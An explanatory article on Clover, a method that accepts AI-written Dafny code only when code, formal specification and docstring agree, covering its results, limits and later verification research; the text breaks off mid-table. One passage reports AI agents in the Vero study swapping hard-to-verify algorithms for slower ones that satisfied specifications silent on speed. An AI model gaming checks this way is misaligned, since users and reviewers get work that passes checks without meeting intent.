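# Limits and criticisms of Clover, Chuyue Sun's method for checking AI-written code

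## What Clover checks and what its authors reported

Clover, short for Closed-Loop Verifiable Code Generation, is a method for deciding whether to trust AI-written code. It accepts the code only if the code, a formal specification and a plain-language description all agree. Stanford University's directory page *Chuyue (Livia) Sun* lists Sun as a PhD student in computer science who entered in autumn 2022, and her Stanford homepage gives Clark Barrett as her adviser. Sun and Ying Sheng contributed equally to Clover, and Barrett and Oded Padon are the other two authors. A first version came out in 2023. The published text is Sun, Sheng and colleagues' *Clover* (2024), from the first International Symposium on AI Verification in Montreal.

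### What a Dafny proof establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a formal specification for every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. A specification consists of preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy before a function runs, and postconditions, which the result must satisfy afterwards.

Clover's main experiments use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes the specification next to the code. Dafny translates the claim that the code meets the specification into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that tries to prove them automatically.

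The running example in the Clover paper is a function named maxArray, which finds the largest number in an array (a numbered row of values, counted from zero). It comes with a docstring, the plain-language description of what the function should do, and a specification of three lines:

| Part | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | Find the maximal element in an integer array | |
| Precondition | `requires a.Length >= 1` | The array `a` has at least one element |
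| First postcondition | `ensures exists k :: 0<=k<a.Length && m==a[k]` | The result `m` equals some element of the array |
| Second postcondition | `ensures forall k :: 0<=k<a.Length ==> m>=a[k]` | No element is larger than `m` |

The code sets `m` to the first element, `a[0]`, then moves an index `i` along the rest of the array and replaces `m` with any element that is at least as large. The precondition is needed because an empty array has no `a[0]`.

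Loops are harder to verify because the solver cannot run them for every possible array. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. For maxArray the invariant has three clauses: `i` lies between 0 and the length of the array, `m` is at least as large as each of the first `i` elements, and `m` equals one of the first `i` elements. Dafny then proves the invariant by induction. Before the first pass, `i` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`, so all three clauses hold. If they hold before a pass, they also hold after it, because the pass compares `m` with one new element and keeps the larger. When the loop stops, `i` equals the length of the array, so the last two clauses cover the whole array and match the two postconditions.

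### Why the proof is not enough

All of this checks the code only against its specification. Without maxArray's second postcondition, Dafny will accept a function that just returns `a[0]`, because `a[0]` is an element of the array. With neither postcondition, Dafny will accept any function body that runs safely and terminates, whatever number it returns.

This is a practical worry with generated code, because the same model may write both the code and the specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give an example close to maxArray. The specification for a "maximum" function requires only that the result be non-negative, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 verifies. They also ran the model Claude Opus 4.7 through their reproduction of another group's Dafny pipeline on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems. Dafny accepted 99.1%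 of the samples, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so the acceptance rate alone is a very misleading guide to what Dafny proved. The worked example in that pipeline's prompt had no postcondition either, so the 94.7% probably reflects how the pipeline sets the task more than what the model can do.

Sun and her co-authors also see the specification as the difficult part. They split formal verification into three steps: building a mathematical model of the program, writing the specification, and proving that the model satisfies the specification. Existing tools largely automate the first and last steps. Traditionally, a human expert has had to write the specification and make sure it captures what the program is for. Sun and her co-authors propose having the AI write the specification too, then testing it against the code and the docstring.

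### The six checks on maxArray

Clover has a generation phase, in which some process produces the code, specification and docstring, and a verification phase, which checks them regardless of how they were produced. Verification requires each part to be precise enough to determine a single correct output for every input, which rules out a docstring such as "return some element of the array".

Clover checks each pair of the three parts in both directions, making six checks. One is the Dafny proof. The other five are reconstruction tests, in which Clover gives a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4 in the experiments) one part, has it rebuild another, and compares the result with the original. A program has to pass all six checks. The "anno" in the check labels is short for "annotations", the authors' word for a specification.

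1. anno-sound: Dafny verifies the code against the specification, by the induction described above.
2. anno-complete: GPT-4 sees the specification and a signature with the function's name changed to "foo", and writes the code. For maxArray its version started the index at 0 instead of 1 and used an ordinary if-statement, with the same results. This check is the main guard against trivial specifications, since a specification without postconditions gives GPT-4 nothing from which to work out that the function should find a maximum.
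3. doc2anno: GPT-4 sees the docstring and the signature, and writes a specification. The docstring in this demonstration is slightly fuller than the one in the table, in that it mentions `m` and `a` by name. GPT-4 wrote `a.Length > 0` where the original has `a.Length >= 1`, and turned the inequality round to `a[k] <= m`. The text differs and the meaning does not.
4. anno2doc: GPT-4 sees the specification and writes three docstrings. One match with the original is enough. Its first attempt for maxArray mentioned both that `m` is at least as large as everything in the array and that `m` is itself in the array.
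5. code2doc: GPT-4 does the same starting from the code. Clover first inserts the preconditions into the code as assert statements, because the function body on its own does not contain them.
6. doc2code: GPT-4 writes code from the docstring. If the code fails to compile, GPT-4 sees the compiler's error messages but not the verifier's, so that nothing except the docstring guides it.

In Clover's checks, the loop invariant counts as part of the code. It refers to variables such as `i` that exist only inside the function body, so it would make no sense in a standalone specification.

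### How Clover compares two versions

A rebuilt part seldom matches the original word for word, so Clover's results depend heavily on how it checks whether two versions are equivalent. It uses a different method for each kind of part.

For code, Clover runs the original and reconstructed versions on five test inputs and treats them as equivalent if all five outputs match. The five arrays for maxArray are [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], [−1, −2, −3, −4, −5], [0, 0, 0], [5, 10] and [99]. In each, the largest element is first or last, so a function that returned the larger of the first and last elements would match on all five but be wrong on [1, 9, 2]. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imprecise but judge it good enough for programs this simple. The Dafny proof also limits the effect of a wrong match, because the original code must still meet its own specification.

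To compare two specifications, Clover writes their equivalence as a lemma, a small theorem, and has Dafny try to prove it. It checks preconditions and postconditions separately, and in each case the old conditions must hold exactly when the new ones do. This is by far the strictest of the comparisons. If Dafny finds a proof, the two specifications are equivalent. But Dafny can fail to prove a true equivalence, and Clover then counts a good reconstruction as a failure.

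To compare two docstrings, Clover prompts GPT-4 for a yes or no answer on whether they describe exactly the same behaviour. It uses a fresh call, so the context doesn't show that GPT-4 wrote one of them. The authors acknowledge that the method leans towards acceptance. GPT-4 detects contradictions between docstrings but often misses a detail that appears in only one of them.

A language model's output also varies from run to run, so a correct program can fail a check because of one bad attempt. Clover therefore repeats each check k times and counts it as passed if any attempt passes. Within each attempt, GPT-4 separately gets up to three tries at producing Dafny that compiles. A higher k makes both correct and incorrect programs more likely to pass, and the only safeguard against accepting more incorrect ones is that a program must pass all six checks.

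### CloverBench and the results

No existing set of test programs met the authors' requirements, so they wrote one, CloverBench. It holds 60 small Dafny programs of the sort found in introductory textbooks, each a single function without helper functions. Every program has a correct version, which the authors checked by hand, and four incorrect variants:

- one with a strengthened or weakened docstring, and the code and specification intact;
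- one with a weakened specification, and the code and docstring intact;
- one with the specification and the docstring weakened together, so that they still agree with each other;
- one with the code and the specification both altered, so that they agree with each other and conflict with the docstring.

The group's own blog summary, Stanford AI Lab's *Clover*, lists three incorrect variants per program, but the published paper has four, for a total of 240. All 240 pass the Dafny proof by design, so Dafny alone would have accepted them all. The authors left out variants in which the altered code no longer meets the specification, because Dafny rejects those immediately. They also left out variants with all three parts changed, reasoning that these would be either nonsense or a version of some other correct program.

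Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) with k = 1 and 52 (87%) with k = 10. It accepted none of the 240 incorrect variants at either setting. It also accepted no incorrect programs in a smaller run on Dafny code from another research group. The false rejections came mostly from GPT-4's faulty reconstructions, which were often invalid Dafny.

The doc2anno check, with its strict comparison by lemma, caught all 60 variants with a weakened specification and an intact docstring, and all 60 with altered code and specification. It did much worse when the specification and docstring had been weakened together, as expected, since it compares exactly those two parts. It caught 44 of those 60 variants at k = 1 and only 30 at k = 10, so the extra attempts that helped correct programs also made it miss more incorrect ones. The best single check on this group at k = 10 was code2doc, which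 caught 43. The unaltered code still contained the full behaviour, so a docstring rebuilt from it could expose what the weakened one lacked. Every one of the 60 failed at least one check, but Clover needed the combination of checks to reject them all.

The authors also tested Clover in its intended role as a filter on a model's output. They gave GPT-4 only the docstrings and had it write both the code and the specification. It got 24 of the 60 programs right on the first attempt. Over 20 independent attempts per program, it produced at least one correct answer for 41. Clover accepted at least one correct answer for 39 of those 41 programs and no incorrect ones, without anyone having to sort the answers by hand.

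All of these results are from GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a lot since. By September 2025, at least one of the models tested in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) could solve 82.2% of its Dafny tasks, in which a model writes code that verifies against a given specification. In October 2026, Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Neither figure can replace Clover's 87%, because writing verified code is a different task from judging whether three parts agree. But a better model should make fewer of the syntax errors that led Clover to reject correct programs.

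### The Clover hypothesis

The Clover hypothesis is that if all six checks pass, the code is correct with respect to its specification, the specification captures everything the code does, and both match the docstring.

The three parts are not equally well supported. Dafny proves the first, provided that Dafny itself works properly. The second and third depend on the reconstruction tests, which rely on GPT-4's ability to rebuild one text from another and on comparisons that range from a formal proof to a model's yes-or-no answer. All three parts concern agreement among the texts that Clover receives. Sun and colleagues assume that the docstring precisely describes what the user wanted. If the docstring, specification and code all contain the same mistake, the six checks cannot detect it.

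## Whether agreement shows that the code is right

A proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification captures what the user wanted. This is known as the specification problem. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) explains that no verifier can solve it, because no algorithm can compare the user's informal intention with a formal specification.

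### What Clover adds to a proof

Task 803 in MBPP-DFY-50, a set of 50 Dafny programs that another research group translated by hand from Python, is a real case where Clover's use of the docstring helps. The function, IsPerfectSquare, takes a non-negative integer `n` and should return true exactly when `n` is a perfect square. It has two postconditions:

- `ensures result == true ==> (exists i: int :: 0 <= i <= n && i * i == n)`
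- `ensures result == false ==> (forall a: int :: 0 < a*a < n ==> a*a != n)`

The condition on true results is fine. The condition on false results is a tautology. It holds whatever the program does, because it covers only squares smaller than `n`, which can never equal `n`. A function that always returned false would therefore pass verification, even though it gives the wrong answer for 9.

The code in the dataset is correct, and only the specification is wrong. The docstring rules out every integer whose square is `n`, without the specification's stray bound, so the two disagree. Dafny accepts the entry and Clover rejects it. Task 576 in the same set is worse because the function, as Sun and colleagues print it, actually returns false on every input. It still verifies, since its only postcondition is also a tautology. Clover rejects that entry too.

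### From agreement to correctness

In both tasks Clover had a correct docstring to work from. To get from "all six checks pass" to "the code does what the user wanted", three premises have to hold:

1. There is a docstring precise enough to settle the output for every input.
2. The docstring matches what the user wants.
3. GPT-4's reconstructions are reliable, so they match the original when two parts agree and differ from it when the parts disagree.

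Descriptions precise enough for Clover are hard to write. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, reused MBPP-DFY-50 for their own benchmark and found that descriptions like these can be too short and ambiguous for writing specifications, so they rewrote them by hand. The median description in their benchmark has 110 words, while the median function has nine lines of code. Ordinary requests are much less precise. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) considers a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. Someone has to resolve this ambiguity before Clover starts.

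Even a docstring that seems clear can leave out something the user cares about. The docstring given to GPT-4 for maxArray, "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a", doesn't mention empty arrays. Its author assumed that the array has at least one element. GPT-4 made the same assumption when it rebuilt the specification, despite an instruction in its prompt not to. The two specifications matched and all the checks passed. If the user needed a function that handles empty arrays, say by returning 0, Clover would still accept this one, although its code starts by reading `a[0]`, which an empty array does not have.

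Clover rejected two MBPP-DFY-50 entries whose specifications require a non-empty array but whose docstrings state that arrays can be empty. Adding one sentence to each docstring could have changed the results.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that Clover cannot detect an edge case missing from all three parts, but they say this is rare. They expect a language model to understand a task much as people do because it learns from a vast amount of human writing, and they did not encounter the problem in their experiments.

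The experiments could not have measured how rare a consistent shared mistake is, because such a mistake can only be in category C7, the variants with all three parts altered, and they left that category out. The paper's reason for omitting it is fair but limited. If all three parts of maxArray described finding the minimum, Clover ought to accept them, because they would make a correct minimum function. They are a mistake only if the user asked for the maximum, and CloverBench records what the user asked for only in the docstring. So the 240 rejections are no evidence about shared omissions. The point about training data is also weaker than it looks, since a model that has learned human habits will tend to make the same unstated assumptions as the human author.

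### The theorem about reconstruction tests

Sun and colleagues offer a theorem to support the premise about GPT-4's reliability. It concerns a single reconstruction test, for example from docstring to specification. Given a docstring, GPT-4 may write many different specifications, some more likely than others. Specifications that are logically equivalent form a group, and the most likely group is called GPT-4's dominant interpretation of the docstring. The test draws one specification from GPT-4 and accepts if it is equivalent to the original.

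The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Alignment.** If the docstring and specification really agree, the specification matches GPT-4's dominant interpretation with probability c₁, which is close to 1. If they disagree, it matches with probability c₀, which is close to 0.
- **Concentration.** With probability at least p, also close to 1, GPT-4's output is predictable in the following sense. When an agreeing pair matches the dominant interpretation, GPT-4 produces that interpretation at least a fraction l of the time (30%, for instance). When a disagreeing pair does not match it, GPT-4 produces any other given interpretation at most a tiny fraction u of the time.

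The test therefore accepts an agreeing pair with probability at least l × p × c₁, and a disagreeing pair with probability at most c₀ + (1 − c₀)(1 − p) + (1 − c₀) × p × u. The three terms of the second bound cover a systematic misreading, a failure of the concentration assumption (the bound counts every such case as an acceptance), and a fluke.

For illustration, take c₁ = 0.95, c₀ = 0.02, p = 0.98, l = 0.6 and u = 0.01. For k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − l)ᵏ replaces l and 1 − (1 − u)ᵏ replaces u:

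| | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting an agreeing pair | at least 56% | at least 93% |
| Chance of accepting a disagreeing pair | at most 4.9% | at most 13.1% |

Repetition widens the gap between the two rows, which is why Sun and her coauthors recommend it. It also lets more incorrect code through, because every extra attempt is another chance of a fluke. It doesn't reduce c₀, which contributes two percentage points in both columns. If GPT-4's usual interpretation of a docstring is wrong in the same way as the specification, asking ten times will mostly produce the same interpretation.

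The theorem assumes a perfect comparison between the two versions. It also assumes that each docstring is consistent with only one meaning of the specification, so it doesn't cover ambiguous docstrings. Sun and coauthors don't extend it to all six checks, because the checks are not independent. At k = 1, multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks gives a predicted 59% of correct programs passing all six, but 75% did, because programs that are easy for one check tend to be easy for the others. The checks may also be correlated on wrong programs, so that one misreading gets past several of them.

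### How well the reconstructions worked

When Sun's team weakened both the docstring and the specification (category C3), the six checks together rejected all 60 variants, but the specification-to-docstring check alone rejected only 4 at k = 10. This low count is expected, because the docstring and specification agree by construction and the check should pass them.

The variants with a weakened specification and an intact docstring are a better test of the docstring comparison, because the specification-to-docstring check should reject all of them. It rejected 24 of 60 at k = 1 and 13 at k = 10.

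The check meant to catch incomplete specifications also did badly on these variants. GPT-4 had to rebuild the code from a specification with something missing, and at k = 10 the check rejected only 16 of 60. In the other 44, GPT-4 wrote code that matched the original on all five test inputs. Some of the missing requirements may not matter on those inputs. But Sun and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4 can sometimes write the right code from an incomplete description, perhaps because it has seen similar programs in training. They found that a descriptive function name reveals a lot about the intended code, so this check uses the name "foo". To some extent, then, the check measures how familiar GPT-4 is with textbook programs. Only the check that uses Dafny's strict comparison of specifications caught all 60.

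### Tests, and questions for the user

Later researchers have looked for evidence from outside the three parts. In 2024, Lahiri proposed testing the specification itself on examples with known answers. His tool replaces the function's body with the expected output for one input, and Dafny tries to prove that the postconditions hold in that case. A sound specification passes every test. To measure completeness, the tool changes the expected output in up to five ways per test and counts how many wrong outputs the specification rules out. On task 803, changing the answer for 9 from true to false would expose the tautology.

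Lahiri tried this on specifications that human reviewers had already graded, from the project behind MBPP-DFY-50. The reviewers had graded one specification "strong" for a function that should return the elements two arrays share. For the arrays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the correct answer is 4, 5, but the specification also permits 4 alone because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. The tool could handle 64 of 153 specifications and found at least three that the reviewers had overrated in this way. It also found errors in the tests, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

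In his 2026 article, Lahiri argues that only the user can finally settle whether a specification is right. Citing Clover, he lists cross-checking between code, docstrings and formal annotations as one useful signal, alongside tests and targeted questions to the user. TiCoder, a system he worked on, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a small study of TiCoder with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

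One question of this kind would clarify the request to remove duplicates. It probably wouldn't help with the empty array, because if every candidate program assumes a non-empty array, there is no disagreement to ask about.

### Comparison with a reference specification

Benchmarks can use a human-written reference specification as a stand-in for the user's intention. In *VERINA*, Ye and colleagues do this for 189 tasks in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, with 59 of the tasks translated from CloverBench programs. They compare the generated specification with the reference on test cases. They describe Clover as one of only two earlier projects to cover code, specifications and proofs, but criticise it for merging specification and proof generation into one task, so the two can't be evaluated separately. They also want the model to write the code and the specification independently,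 since otherwise one may restate the other. This prevents copying, but the model can still make the same wrong assumption in both.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard on 161 Lean problems by requiring the model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference. The paper does not discuss Clover. Its annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each reference and another 15 reviewing each other's work.

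In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit the CLEVER benchmark and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of the findings. For another 13 problems, the description supports more than one sensible specification, so a model can write a good one and still fail. Clover's docstring-to-specification check has the same weakness, which would lead to a false rejection.

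### What VerusEval found

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, measured how far a verifier's approval can be from a good specification. They used Verus, a verifier for a subset of the Rust language. Four generation workflows and five language models, in 18 combinations of workflow, model and prompt style, produced 13,716 files for 762 tasks. Each file contained code, a generated specification and a proof. Verus accepted 7,134 of them, and the researchers put 7,081 of those through three further checks:

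- whether the precondition is impossible to satisfy or the postcondition is always true;
- whether the specification gives the right verdict on a suite of correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs;
- whether Verus can prove it equivalent to a reference specification.

Only 42.3% got through all three without being flagged. In one typical failure, the function should return a shortest list from a collection, but the generated specification required the right length without requiring the result to come from the collection. For a collection containing only the lists [1], [2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9].

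The other 57.7% are not necessarily wrong, because Verus can fail to prove a true equivalence. For 55% of the flagged files, a failed proof is the only evidence. For 44.7% of them, or about 24% of all accepted files, there is a concrete counterexample or a proof that part of the specification is empty.

Input-output tests helped but missed many errors. Of the files that passed every available test, Verus could prove 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The tests caught 334 of 415 variants whose postconditions the researchers had deliberately weakened. A language model acting as judge was more lenient. It gave the accepted specifications an average of 0.93 out of 1 for consistency with their code, while Verus could prove 46.8% of them equivalent to the reference. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason to be wary of Clover's use of GPT-4 to compare docstrings.

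The references had problems here too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 that looked suspicious and judged 36 of them to be probably defective. Because the 61 were not a random sample, this result gives no defect rate for the whole set. One of the 36 belongs to min_array, the counterpart of maxArray for finding the minimum, and fails to require that the minimum be an element of the array. All 11 accepted files for this task, from five different models, included that requirement. When the researchers added it to the reference, 10 of the 11 files could be proved equivalent to the corrected reference. In this case the models agreed on a correct requirement that the reference lacked, which is some support for Clover's basic idea. The researchers described Clover but did not run it, so it is unknown how many of the faulty files Clover would have accepted.

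### Why Clover does not rely on unit tests

Clover uses test inputs to compare two versions of the code, but it has no tests that check whether the code does what the user wants. Sun and colleagues considered adding unit tests and left the idea for later work. They acknowledged that tests are a quick sanity check, but argued that good tests can be harder to generate than specifications, and that users may lose confidence in tests nobody can explain. A model also has to work out the expected outputs, which language models could not do reliably for long computations. Tests also give a weaker guarantee than a specification.

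The *VerusEval* results support the last point. Expected outputs can be hard to work out, but a trusted program can produce them, as Wang and colleagues' reference implementations did. Clover has no trusted program, only the code it is checking. Tests made from that code would inherit its mistakes, so the user would have to supply the expected outputs. The worry about explanation seems overstated for small examples. "For an empty array, return 0" is easier to understand than most postconditions, and it would have exposed the problem with maxArray. Sun's later system VeriStruct, which verifies data structures in Rust, does use unit tests.

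## From textbook programs to real codebases

Sun and colleagues limited CloverBench to single methods without helper functions because they wanted to start with the most basic case. This restriction and Clover's rule that each part must determine a single output for every input together exclude most ordinary software.

### What the restrictions leave out

The unique-output rule follows from how reconstruction tests work. Suppose a function should return the position of any 7 in an array, and the array contains two 7s. The original code might return the first position and GPT-4's reconstruction the second. Both are right, but they differ, so Clover counts a failure. It can't distinguish a specification that leaves a choice open on purpose from one that is missing a requirement. Route planners and schedulers often have to choose between equally good answers like these.

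Concurrent programs have a related problem. When several threads use the same data, the result can depend on which thread reaches it first, so there may be no single correct output to compare.

CloverBench includes functions that change an array in place, but no groups of functions that share data. In a module for bank accounts, for example, deposits and withdrawals change the same balance, and neither may break a rule such as "the balance is never negative". Clover checks one function at a time and has no way to state a rule for the whole module.

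Clover also doesn't check performance. The Clover paper points out that a specification can require a sorted array but can't easily require a particular sorting algorithm. A slow sort can therefore pass in place of a fast one.

### The run on MBPP-DFY-50

MBPP-DFY-50 gives some idea of how much the restrictions matter, because another group wrote its 50 programs for its own purposes. With k = 10, the results were:

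| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Out of scope: needs helper functions or predicates | 15 |
| Out of scope: docstring too imprecise | 2 |
| Accepted, and correct | 24 |
| Rejected, and wrong | 6 |
| Rejected, but correct | 3 |

A third of a set of small exercises was out of scope before any check ran. Clover accepted 24 of the 27 correct programs that remained, or 89%.

"Wrong" here means that the three parts disagree, so the code may be fine. Besides tasks 803 and 576 and the two entries about empty arrays, Clover rejected task 632, which moves zeros to the end of an array, and task 644, which reverses the first `k` elements. According to its docstring, the method in task 632 always works, but its specification requires at least two elements. The docstring for task 644 allows `k` to be 0 or 1, but its specification doesn't. The paper's main text lists five faulty preconditions and one trivial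 postcondition, although its appendix entries look more like four and two.

Nobody planted these six errors, so they are better evidence of Clover's usefulness than the variants in CloverBench, but six is a very small number.

### Programs from docstrings alone

The 39 programs that came through the docstring-only experiment include some very simple functions. GPT-4 got 12 programs right in all 20 tries, among them four versions of a function that triples a number and one that returns 7. For maxArray, GPT-4 was right in 15 tries, and Clover accepted 13 of those.

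GPT-4 failed all 20 tries on each of 19 programs, including bubble sort, selection sort and reversing an array. These are standard exercises, so the difficulty was probably in the specifications and loop invariants. Two other experiments support this. When GPT-4 had the specification and docstring, plus feedback from Dafny, it wrote correct code for 53 of the 60 programs. When it had the finished code and had to write the specification and loop invariants, it succeeded on 41 and failed on both sorting programs.

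### How much the zero proves

Sun and colleagues put no margin of error on their result of no false acceptances, so the calculation here is the writer's own. If Clover's true rate of false acceptance is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on r:

| If the independent cases are | Upper bound on false acceptance |
|---|---|
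| the 240 incorrect variants | about 1.2% |
| the 60 programs behind them | about 5% |
| the 6 wrong entries in MBPP-DFY-50 | about 39% |

The variants come in groups of four based on the same program, so they aren't fully independent, and the second row is safer to use. Even 60 overstates the number of independent programs, because four of them triple a number. At a rate of 1.2%, Clover would accept 120 of every 10,000 wrong programs.

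Sun and colleagues note that they made the variants hard to reject, since every one passes Dafny. They expect Clover to accept wrong programs less often in a more natural mix. The docstring-only experiment offers some support. Its per-program results add up to 652 incorrect outputs, and Clover accepted none of them. However, Dafny alone may have rejected many of these, and the results don't show how many.

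These bounds don't apply to programs unlike those in the tests. Sun and colleagues also caution that GPT-4's training data may have included the test material, a problem called data contamination. They wrote the programs themselves in a language that few people use, but they think there is a considerable chance that GPT-4 was trained on similar code from elsewhere. This could affect the results in both directions, because familiarity helps GPT-4 rebuild correct programs but also fill gaps in weak specifications. CloverBench can't show how either rate would change on unfamiliar code. Sun and colleagues planned to add more sophisticated examples.

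### ClassInvGen: rules for a whole class

Sun's later work moved to code whose functions share data. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write class invariants for C++ data structures. A class invariant is a condition that must hold before and after every public operation. In an AVL tree, a search tree that keeps itself balanced, one invariant is that the two branches below any node differ in height by at most 1.

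GPT-4o also writes tests, which are sequences of operations with no expected results. ClassInvGen inserts each candidate invariant at the start and end of every operation and runs the tests. If the invariant fails, GPT-4o tries up to three times to repair it before ClassInvGen discards it. On nine standard data structures, the share of invariants that passed a separate set of unit tests was 77% without this filter and 100% with it.

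The team also tried ClassInvGen on a 1,635-line class in Z3, the SMT solver that Dafny uses. One of Z3's main authors judged 11 distinct invariants correct and useful, including the two the developers had already written, and judged two others wrong.

ClassInvGen handles much larger programs than those in CloverBench, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Its tests show only that an invariant held in the runs that were tried. Filtering also depends on the code being right, so if a bug makes the code violate a correct invariant, ClassInvGen discards the invariant and leaves the bug.

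### VeriStruct: proofs for whole modules

*VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) returned to formal proof, this time for complete data-structure modules in Verus. The paper appeared at TACAS, a verification conference, in April 2026. VeriStruct takes Rust code and unit tests, with no docstring, and adds everything Verus needs without changing the original code or tests.

The paper's main example is a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue that stores its items in an array and wraps round to the start when it reaches the end. Two fields, `head` and `tail`, mark where the queue begins and ends. VeriStruct adds four kinds of annotation:

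1. An abstraction, which Verus calls a view, describes the data mathematically. For the ring buffer, it consists of the sequence of stored items and the buffer's capacity, so later specifications can ignore the wrapping.
2. A type invariant plays the same role as a class invariant. Here, `head` and `tail` must be valid positions in the array, and the array can't have zero length.
3. Preconditions and postconditions describe each function in terms of the abstraction. The function `is_full`, for instance, must return true exactly when the sequence is one item shorter than the capacity.
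4. Proof code, including loop invariants, gives Verus the hints it needs to complete the proof.

OpenAI's o1 model first plans which of the four a module needs. It then writes three versions of each, and VeriStruct keeps the one that lets Verus verify the most functions. For the ring buffer, o1 sometimes produced an abstraction that just listed the array, `head` and `tail`. That would have filled the later specifications with index arithmetic, so VeriStruct has a refinement step that prompts o1 for a simpler abstraction. o1 then has up to five rounds to make repairs, using an error message from Verus and instructions for that type of error.

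The unit tests are meant to rule out trivial specifications. Verus tries to prove their assertions instead of running them, and it relies on the specification of each function called. Suppose a test adds 5 to an empty ring buffer, removes an item and asserts that the item is 5. If the specification for removal doesn't constrain the result, Verus can't prove the assertion. VeriStruct then uses o1 to strengthen the postcondition of the function called just before the failed assertion.

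VeriStruct verified 128 of 129 functions across 11 modules, counting test functions. The one failure was in a module for the nodes of a search tree. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, verified 102 with the newer model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and o1 without the VeriStruct workflow verified 52. VeriStruct doesn't compare reconstructions, so it doesn't need Clover's unique-output rule. The modules include some concurrent code, such as a read-write lock, but VeriStruct leaves complex concurrent data structures to future work.

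A specification can pass every test and still be too weak, as in *VerusEval*, so the value of the 128 verified functions depends on the tests. Sun and colleagues found high-coverage tests difficult and laborious to write, so they used a language model to help, and they plan to build this into VeriStruct. That would save work but bring back the risk of the same mistake appearing in both the tests and the specification, and VeriStruct has no docstring to check them against.

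### Operating systems, storage and concurrent code

Other groups have since studied much larger systems. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks extracted from eight Rust systems, including an operating system and a storage system. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) uses six Rust projects and removes the supporting lemmas in stages. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) focuses on concurrent code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) has agents write both code and proofs for whole repositories in Lean, and lists Clover among earlier work limited to individual functions.

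| Study | Specifications | What the AI writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (VeriStruct) | AI writes them | Specifications and proofs | 128 of 129 functions |
| Yang and colleagues | Given | Proofs | 94% of 849 tasks |
| Silva and colleagues | Given | Proofs and supporting lemmas | 52 of 60 targets with no lemmas given |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Given | Missing parts of proofs | 85% of 75 single tasks; 8 of 17 full modules |
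| Ye and colleagues (Vero) | Given | Code and proofs | 27 of 43 repositories |

Only VeriStruct had to write its own specifications. In the other four studies, people had already decided what each function should do, so those results don't show whether an AI can write correct specifications.

Textbook programs have little in common with systems code. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that eleven CloverBench programs are now part of VerusBench, a set of 150 small tasks. Yang and colleagues found that a VerusBench task has 8 lines of specification on average and hardly ever needs a helper lemma, while loop invariants make up 64% of its proof. Their own systems tasks average 498 lines of specification and 2.6 helper lemmas, and loop invariants account for less than 2% of the proofs. CloverBench therefore tests the writing of loop invariants, which systems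 code seldom needs, but not the helper lemmas it often needs.

The 94% comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which could use the statements of the human experts' lemmas but not their proofs. On the 460 tasks with such lemmas, removing them reduced its success rate from 92% to 87%. Without the lemmas, it proved only 41% of the tasks in the hardest project, a controller for Kubernetes server clusters. Yang and colleagues also found that a specialised workflow helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81% with a general coding agent and 67% with the specialised workflow, so VeriStruct's lead over Claude Code may not last.

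Long proofs are still difficult for newer models. GPT-6 Sol proved 52 of the 60 targets in *SeVerus* with no lemmas given, but Silva and colleagues estimate that it can reliably solve only 35% of the intermediate stages. The figures differ because a few very long proofs account for most of the stages. In the longest, with 655 lemmas, GPT-6 Sol was reliable for only the first 23 of 894 stages.

The best agent in *Vero*, which used GPT-5.5, satisfied 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. It often failed to find the invariants that several parts of a repository share. In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The simpler code met every specification because none of them covered speed.

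*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports a stronger result, in which an agent with Claude Opus 4.7 proved every targeted lemma in the proof assistant Coq. Here too, the researchers supplied the statements to be proved. Yang and colleagues write that they have no evidence that models are good at turning a whole project's goal into the right specification for each function.

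## What Dafny and its proof tools cost

Clover's proof tools are costly to use even on textbook programs. There are four separate costs:

- writing specifications and loop invariants, which ordinary code doesn't need;
- working in Dafny, a rare language that models know less well than Python;
- proofs that fail although the statement is true;
- repeated calls to a language model.

### Why Clover refused correct programs

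Clover refused 15 of the 60 correct CloverBench programs at k = 1 and 8 at k = 10. The pass rates for the five reconstruction tests show where the trouble was:

| What GPT-4 had to write | Passed at k = 1 | Passed at k = 10 |
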